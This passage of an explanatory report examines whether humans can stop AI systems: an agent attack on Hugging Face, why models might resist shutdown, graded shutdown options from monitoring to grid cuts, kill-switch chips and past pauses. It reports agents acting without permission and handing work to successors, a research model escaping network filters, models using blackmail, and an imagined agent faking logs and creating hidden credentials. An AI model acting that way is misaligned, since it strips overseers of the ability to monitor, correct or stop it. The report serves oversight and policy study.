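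By then the attack was over. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but thinks an unexpected external process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, but found one more copy running on 29 July. It later paused some of its other training.

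Neither account describes resistance to shutdown. The agents acted without permission, but nobody ordered them to stop during the attack, so the incident does not show whether they would have obeyed. METR did not examine in detail how the agents' runs ended, so it could have missed resistance at that point.

However, the agents' project could continue after any one of them stopped. They kept backups of their notes in case of interruptions, and one that was running out of time passed its findings to a successor with the same task. On 19 July, agents in a separate test used material that earlier agents had left to regain control of an internal system. Stopping an agent therefore does not always stop the work it started, even if the agent does not resist.

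The evidence has other gaps. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators could not run the main model, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although it had played a small part in the attack. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complained that the investigation was too narrow and that OpenAI had too much control for it to count as independent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nonetheless calls the incident a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence.

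### Survival, the task or confusion

Three explanations have come up repeatedly: a stable drive to survive, excessive pursuit of a task, and confusion about instructions. Each would lead to different behavior, so the results so far can help tell them apart.

| Result | Drive to survive | Excessive pursuit of a task | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models shut down when they had finished their work | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
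| Models complied with clear orders, even when told they would be wiped | Counts against | Fits if clear orders outrank the task | Fits |
| Most models used blackmail without an explicit goal | Fits | Counts against | Possible, since some distrusted the set-up |
| Agents risked ending their own runs to help others | Counts against | Fits where their own task seemed lost | No clear bearing |

Resistance to being stopped would be evidence of a stable drive to keep running if it persisted across many kinds of task, after the work was done and despite clear orders. The evidence would be stronger if the model sacrificed its task to keep running. The blackmail results come closest to such evidence, but the scenario was artificial. Excessive pursuit of a task explains most of the other results, and OpenAI's own findings support this explanation. Agents were more likely to join the message board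 the longer they could work on a problem, and cheating had increased during the main model's training.

The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can address confusion by writing clearer instructions, and excessive persistence by changing what they reward in training. A drive to survive would be harder to fix, because a model might comply only while it was too weak to resist. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it provides to customers. Instructions can therefore greatly reduce such behaviour, at least in current models.

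Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how reassuring this was. One argued, as in Russell's coffee machine example, that each new task gives a model a new reason to avoid shutdown, so obeying a clear order shows only that the order currently outweighs that reason. One of the researchers replied that if developers can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also tell it that accepting shutdown always comes first. The researcher was much more worried about models with long-term goals of their own.

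Why a highly capable system resists would make little immediate difference to the people trying to stop it, though. A model that mistakes a real shutdown for a puzzle could disable the switch just as effectively as one trying to preserve itself. In an emergency, the person giving the order may be in a hurry, may not know exactly what the system is doing, and may interrupt it mid-task. Gemini complied at once in only 7 per cent of runs under similar conditions.

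## Whether a shutdown can reach every running copy

An AI system that ignores an order to stop still needs machines to run on, so people can try to shut down the machines instead. Whether that works depends on how many machines are running the system, who owns them and how quickly someone can reach them.

### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues, a group led by a political scientist at Brown University, asked how American officials could stop an AI that had escaped its operators. Their white paper ranks the possible responses roughly from most precise to bluntest. These responses largely overlap with CSET's intervention levels, but the paper focuses on how each one could fail.

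| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its passwords | The developer or a cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
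| 4. Shut down the building | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many firms must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

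Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Officials would need it only if the developer could not or would not act, the developer had lost control of its monitoring, or nobody could agree in time that the system was out of control. These failures could occur together because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable system could cause every one of them, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or feeding them false data.

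Their argument also weakens the case for cutting the power. A system that could arrange all those failures could probably copy itself elsewhere first, and cutting the power to one building would then not stop it. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Their case for a power cut therefore applies to a moderately capable system that can defeat its owner's controls but cannot spread quickly.

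### An agent on leased servers

An invented case in the white paper illustrates this. A developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

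The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs. Nobody can revoke all of the agent's passwords, since it has been creating new ones through the firm's billing account. The developer cannot step in either, because its licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Only the operator of the building can still shut the machines down, and it would have to believe that a paying customer's computers were attacking hospitals. If the operator refused, officials would need a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that the agent might have time to copy itself while they obtained one.

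Even when a model is not superintelligent, an ordinary contract can mean that the company that understands it is not one of the companies that can switch it off.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the machines, backup power on site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions should act. Finding the machines may be hard because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than those that could train one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise showed that a key need was to establish who was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though they were running in its own test.

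### Losing the grid but not the power

Data centres have batteries and generators that can keep them running through a power cut, whether the cut is accidental or ordered by a government. The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had several such events.

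In July 2024, six faults disturbed the grid's voltage, each for no more than 66 milliseconds, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts left the grid. The American Public Power Association explains that the customers' own equipment disconnected them, not the utility's. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that the data centres had switched to backup power. Another 1,800 megawatts dropped off in February 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

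The largest such event came on 22 July 2026, when a transmission line failed and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM says data centres disconnected in two waves. The first wave raised the voltage on the grid, which caused others to disconnect. Power Magazine notes that the equipment inside the buildings did what its owners had set it to do.

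Most of these events began with brief faults, so they show that backup power starts reliably but not how long it lasts. But The BayNet reports that a substation fire in the summer of 2025 left data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, on backup power for "several days". Generators stop when their fuel runs out, so officials who cut the grid supply would also have to block fuel deliveries. Sending someone inside would be quicker, because many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for firefighters that disconnects the equipment from both the batteries and the mains. However, that person would have to get to the right room, which usually requires the operator's help.

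Some new data centres will barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to generate most of their own electricity, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity between them. They would have other weak points, such as their gas supply. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline that was to supply one of the largest, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle. Blocking a pipeline can delay a data centre for years, but it would be little help in an emergency.

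American officials have some emergency powers over data centres' electricity, but they have used them to protect the supply to other customers. During a heat wave in the summer of 2026, the Department of Energy allowed the grid operator PJM to make large customers switch to their own generators as a last resort before blackouts. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation (Gil, 2026, *Energy Department Wants Data Centers to Stop Draining the Grid*). Such an order takes a data centre off the grid but leaves its computers running. State officials may have no power over the generators either. When a resident of northern Virginia complained that a data centre had run its generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure, the head of the state's environmental regulator replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority" to stop it, according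 to Northern Virginia Magazine.

Governments may also be reluctant to turn off a data centre they regard as strategically important. In 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over the power source for Colossus 2, a huge data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the power source would threaten national security, according to Scientific American. A shutdown would also be expensive. The same article cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, shutting down a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3 million a day in lost revenue.

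### Closed, licensed and downloaded models

A closed model on its developer's own servers is the easiest to stop. The developer knows where it put the weights and can withdraw the service without cutting the power, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, complains that the government had to improvise that shutdown with a trade rule, and that the rule left officials no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". The order did take the models offline, so his complaint is about precision and procedure. Even a developer can miss a copy, though. OpenAI found one still running six days after reporting that it had shut them all down.

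A developer that licenses a closed model to run on someone else's machines may have only a contract to rely on. It can reduce this risk by choosing customers carefully and writing a remote shutdown into the licence. It could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware that regularly requests a key. The agent in the Brown scenario would have been much easier to stop if the developer had taken any of these precautions.

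Nobody has a complete list of who holds copies of an open-weight model. Governments can still seize particular machines or prosecute people who misuse the model, but neither they nor its developer can recall every copy.

Open-weight models also limit what people can achieve by switching off a closed one. The time gained by a shutdown depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

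Suppose a company releases a closed model at the start of January and withdraws it at the start of March after finding that it can help attack power grids. If open-weight models are three months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model in April, so the withdrawal keeps the ability from the public for one month. If they are 12 months behind, it does so for ten. In both cases, the withdrawal would end any harm the closed model was doing, and grid operators could use the extra time to repair the weaknesses it had found. But unless governments also restricted the release of open weights, the withdrawal would only delay the ability's spread.

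Hardware requirements give limited protection against a downloaded model. If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte, the weights fill a terabyte of memory. That is far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop has, but four AI chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold them, and a single server with eight such chips would have room to spare. Such a server draws very roughly 14 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers, so it wouldn't stand out among an electricity company's business customers. Someone with a copy of the model can also compress it to fit on cheaper machines, with some loss of quality.

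An attack could continue after a shutdown even if the agent running it never copied its own weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left notes from which others could pick up their work, and such notes take up almost no space. If an agent on a closed model left its plans and stolen passwords where an open-weight model could use them, the attack might go on even after the developer shut down every copy of the closed model, though the system running it would be somewhat less capable.

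### Stopping a model everywhere at once

If people cannot find the copies one by one, they might consider measures that affect the whole world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures for RAND. He assumes an AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. He considers only measures the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

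The most violent way to try to shut down every copy is to explode nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings, perhaps data centres especially, shield the computers inside them. The pulses could also wreck the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

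Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of it in time. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be more feasible, but it would require control over many organisations, some of them abroad. A capable AI might also find a way around the disruption. Losing the internet would badly harm hospitals, banks and emergency services. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet.

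The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or seek out and delete its copies. This would be more precise, but nobody has shown that it would work, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has already spread around the world, so he gives priority to preventing such a spread and planning with other countries in advance. His conclusion applies to drastic measures that one country takes in a hurry, and much less to a shutdown that several governments have prepared and rehearsed. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, though he thinks a local measure would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where officials know the target. In case regaining control is impossible,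 Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI has fewer systems to attack.

### Chips that need permission to run

Most off-switches need someone to act, but a chip that needs a regular signal to keep running would stop by default. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require an official signal every minute.

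In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a "secure, governable" chip that would run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. In a simple version, the regulator sends the chip a digitally signed message with an expiry date. The chip checks the signature against a key stored inside it, runs until that date and then stops unless a new message has arrived. To stop a rogue system, the regulator would only have to refuse to renew the license. This would work without the operator's cooperation, even if the system had backup generators.

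The length of the licence is a compromise. With a one-minute licence, the regulator could stop an AI almost at once, but a two-minute fault in the licensing system would halt every chip that depended on it. With a 30-day licence, brief faults would do no harm, but an AI that began misbehaving on a random day could run for about 15 more days on average. Designers could add an emergency stop message to a long licence, but it would work only if whoever controlled the machine could not block it.

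Parts of the technology already exist. Phone makers let owners lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel has sold server processors with features that work only after the customer buys a licence. But CNAS thinks such systems would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The owner of a data centre has physical access to the chips, and may have months and a lot of money to spend on defeating the lock.

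Much of the work since then has had the more modest aim of locating chips. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on exported advanced chips. Later that year Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location. These measures were meant to catch smugglers. Location checks do not stop a chip from running, but they could help find the machines running a rogue system, a task that Colgan and colleagues describe as difficult.

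Nvidia opposes putting a kill switch in its chips, arguing in August 2025 that it would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit. Someone who stole the signing key could keep a rogue system running, and the thief could be the AI that the switch was supposed to stop. Someone who sabotaged the licensing system could shut down hospitals. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the switches that the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

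Governments could also abuse the switch. A government that issued all the licences could turn off the computers of a rival country or a newspaper it disliked. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, but Nvidia denied installing any. Pakistan's fears about American nuclear locks suggest that buyers worried about a foreign switch will look for chips without one.

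Dividing the authority would reduce both dangers. If five independent bodies each held a key and a renewal needed three signatures, a thief would have to steal three keys to keep a rogue system running, and at least three bodies would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. However, decisions in an emergency would take longer.

The scheme would also take years to become effective, because chips already in use would keep running without a licence. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink as companies replaced them. CNAS says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all new chips had the mechanism. If one major manufacturer stayed out, its chips would be the obvious choice for anyone who wanted an AI that nobody else could stop.

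### When pulling the plug works

A power cut has to take effect before another copy of the system starts elsewhere, which may leave people very little time. An internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry the terabyte of weights in the earlier example in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its staff to clear a suspicious alert. At 100 megabits per second the transfer would take about 22 hours, and at 10 megabits per second just over nine days. Developers can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun doing this.

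Once a system has spread, stopping every copy at once becomes very difficult. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping any given copy, and the chances are independent, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping all of 300 copies. They can still eliminate the system over time if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. If each copy creates another every ten days on average, and defenders remove each one after about five days, it leaves an average of half a successor and the copies die out, as the SARS outbreaks that began with laboratory escapes did. If removal takes 20 days, each copy leaves an average of two successors, and the number of copies grows despite the removals.

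A physical shutdown is therefore most likely to work on a closed model in a few known buildings, with someone on site who can turn off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply. The operator must also be willing to accept the loss or be quickly ordered to shut the model down. Cutting the power is unlikely to be enough if the machines are hidden or abroad, or if the system can copy itself faster than people can remove the copies. It also cannot remove the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In that case, people can only shut down the copies they find, limit access to the chips that run the rest, and protect the systems those copies might attack.

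## When companies and governments have stopped AI, and for how long

Companies and governments have already stopped advanced AI systems several times. Nearly all of these systems ran on machines whose locations were known to their owners, so they were physically easy to stop. These cases are therefore mostly evidence about who had the authority and willingness to order a stop, on what grounds, and how soon somebody wanted the system back.

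### Nineteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic removed both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

By Anthropic's account, officials acted on little evidence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials about a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model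 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, which rival models could also do. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

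After two weeks, on 26 June, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, which Anthropic said included organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). To get the controls lifted, the company had trained a better filter to block the reported technique, and it now sends blocked requests to an older model, SecurityBrief US reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

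A government can evidently cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a frontier model in one evening, even when its developer disputes the reason. Anthropic had a strong commercial motive to resist, but defying the government would have hurt it more than waiting. The officials who gave the order faced few consequences, and most customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's.

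The early exemption is a small sign of how dependence on AI could limit such orders. Within two weeks, the government had decided to give some organisations the model back, while public access was still unsettled. A government whose own agencies depended on a model would probably want exemptions from the first day. It is also unclear what would justify another such order, since the industry has no shared standard for judging how serious a bypass is, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

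### Regulators in Italy and California

On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator announced an order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' data. It cited a recent data breach, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored the service about four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for users to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI could have left Italy, but it evidently thought the market was worth making the changes.

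The same regulator had less success with a company with no such stake in the country. In January 2025, it issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but its main models were open-weight, so the order did not affect copies that Italians ran themselves.

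In October 2023, California suspended the driverless-car permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. State officials said Cruise had not at first shown them video of the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide. The suspension was meant to be temporary, but it was still in force in December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, which was losing a great deal of money.

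On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The order was much narrower than the one against Cruise because it covered only freeways. A narrow order costs the owner less, so it is easier for a regulator to issue one after an incident that hurt nobody.

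### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI has stopped its own work at least three times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the smallest of these stops. A model trained for very long tasks had failed in ways that the usual tests missed, so OpenAI cut off its staff's access to it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model kept probing its surroundings after it hit restrictions, where earlier models had tended to stop. The same persistence had helped it disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then let staff use it again under restrictions.

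A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its research models wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes this pause to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and customers' products had continued.

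OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about a fifth of what the monitored models need. OpenAI accepted this while its main rival, Anthropic, was moving ahead. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition therefore did not prevent the pause, but it may have kept it short and partial. Neither company was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

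OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline during training found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October in offline environments. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days, but most of the work stopped for less time because the wider pause came after the first run had ended. OpenAI abandoned that first run and planned to start afresh with better alignment.

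On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next frontier model's training from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and give staff time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also postponed some product launches, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026).

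No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model, whereas every other safety stop in this section followed an event that embarrassed a company or alarmed an official. The delay was also easier than the other stops, because training had not begun and Anthropic kept selling all its existing Claude models. The company could afford to wait, having raised $81 billion in a record share sale eleven days earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

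### Thirty-five seconds after a decision

People at OpenAI had every right to stop the model during the September incident, but the automatic shutdown failed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The shutdown should then have ended the run, but the model carried on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

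In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system should also stop the models if it breaks down. As with an expiring chip licence, the drawback is that a fault would interrupt legitimate research.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, not when the model misbehaves. If the system had worked this way in September, and staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have lasted about 19 minutes after the escape instead of about two and three-quarter hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have passed before staff noticed the problem. OpenAI's August rules allow 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 for staff to clear it, so a job could run for about an hour before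 anyone had to stop it.

OpenAI's system stops a training job automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This works because a model that should be offline either has a connection or doesn't. Most misbehaviour is harder to define, so a person will usually have to judge it. The system covers OpenAI's research machines, where stopping a job by mistake wastes some computing time. Stopping a customer's hospital software by mistake would be much more serious, and staff would presumably take longer to decide.

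### A model that users wanted back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version. Few people minded, since they got back a model they already liked.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though software developers kept their access to the old model. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and some described losing it as a bereavement. The next day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers, and they had it within a week.

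OpenAI withdrew the model and then restored it for commercial reasons, but a company would face the same pressure from customers if it withdrew a model for safety. Later that August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Customers had fought hardest to keep a model that other people thought was dangerous, and the parents' complaint was partly about the warmth that had attracted users.

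OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Some of them protested as strongly as before, but OpenAI kept to its decision. Far fewer customers would miss the model this time, though it was technically no easier to switch off.

### Why most of the stops were short

| What stopped | Who decided | How long it lasted | What ended it | What kept running |
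|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy regulator | 4 weeks | Privacy notices and an age check | ChatGPT elsewhere |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | California, then Cruise | For good | Nothing | Rival services |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | A few days | Customers' protests | Access for software developers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Still withdrawn | Nothing | Newer models |
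| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | 19 days | A better filter | Anthropic's other models |
| Reinforcement learning at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Tighter isolation and monitoring | Smaller runs and customers' products |
| OpenAI's most capable research models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 11 days | Repairs, tests and offline training | Less capable models |
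| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | California, then Waymo | At least a week | Still in force on 18 November | City rides |
| Training of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks planned | Due to start in January | Every released model |

A short stop can still be effective. Italy, the Commerce Department and OpenAI each wanted a particular fault fixed, and each stop ended once they were satisfied. If the fault was gone, keeping the system off longer would have achieved nothing. These cases suggest that an off-switch can also be a bargaining tool, because a company losing money every day has a good reason to fix the fault quickly.

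In the stops that lasted, the owners also had their own reasons to stop. General Motors no longer wanted to fund Cruise, and OpenAI had better models than GPT-4o to sell. None of the cases in the table shows people keeping an AI system off for years while its owner still wanted to run it. Permanently shutting down a profitable frontier model would require that, and no government has yet tried.

The table is also a biased sample, because it includes only cases where somebody decided to stop. It leaves out decisions to carry on, such as the one OpenAI's on-call staff made before the Hugging Face attack, and nobody keeps a count of those. The table shows that people can stop an AI system when they choose to, but without that count it is impossible to tell how often they do so when they should.

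Apart from the September fault, the technical means worked, but these stops were easy. As far as anyone has reported, the models and cars in the table did not try to prevent the stop, and the companies that owned them complied. People also had a substitute each time, such as an older model, a rival's product or a human driver. A shutdown of all advanced AI, or of one system that had spread to machines abroad, would have neither advantage.

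### Circuit breakers, ozone, internet blackouts and botnets

Other fields have had to make harder stops than any AI company has. Stock exchanges have to halt trading when people most want to trade. American exchanges automatically stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in less than two weeks.

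In January 2016, China introduced automatic halts to stock trading, which stopped the market for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if they fell 7 per cent. Prices fell through both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market shut within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Many analysts thought it had made the falls worse, because investors hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. A fixed limit on AI could have a similar effect. A company that expected regulators to halt training at a certain level of ability might rush to finish a run, or move copies of a model out of reach, before the regulators could act.

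The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the best example of a worldwide stop that has lasted. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut and later end production of chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries stopped by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with exceptions for a few essential uses. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and created a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so people could keep using refrigerators.

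Even so, someone broke the ban on one chemical, CFC-11. Scientists measuring the air noticed in 2018 that its emissions had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the cheating because releasing thousands of tonnes of gas leaves a measurable trace in the atmosphere. Running a secret copy of an AI model leaves no comparable trace. The protocol shows that countries can agree to give up a profitable technology permanently, but they had good substitutes, gradual deadlines and a way to catch cheats, and a ban on frontier AI would start with none of these fully in place.

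Governments have also shut down the internet despite the cost to their own economies. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet companies to disconnect, and most of the country went offline within hours and stayed offline for about five days. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. India cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019 and did not restore high-speed mobile service everywhere there until February 2021. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

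These cases weaken the claim that modern societies depend too much on digital services for any government to interrupt them. But the rulers who ordered the interruptions were mostly trying to keep control of events, and other people suffered most of the damage. The same governments might hesitate to switch off an AI system that helped them stay in power, so their willingness to accept damage does not show that they would use an off-switch when the public needed it.

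A shutdown may not last if someone works to restore the system. This happened with TrickBot, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order against TrickBot and identified 69 of the servers that ran it. The operators responded by adding 59 more. Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers within about a week, but TrickBot survived.

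Police from eight countries had more success against another botnet, Emotet. They seized its servers in January 2021, and in April they used its own update system to delete it from infected machines. Emotet was spreading again by November because people with access to its code had used TrickBot's network to install a new version. The police had the authority, means and willingness to stop Emotet, and they kept it off for about ten months.

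A botnet is a better guide to a rogue AI than any of the products in the table, because its operators hide, adapt and rebuild. The comparison is still imperfect, because Emotet needed human criminals to bring it back, and police can arrest them. An AI agent that could rent servers and copy itself would not need anyone to restart it.

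## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

Microsoft had to get a court's permission before it could disable TrickBot's servers. American officials who wanted to stop a rogue AI would also need a legal basis, and Congress has never passed a law designed to give them one. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that this leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions".

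### What American officials can order now

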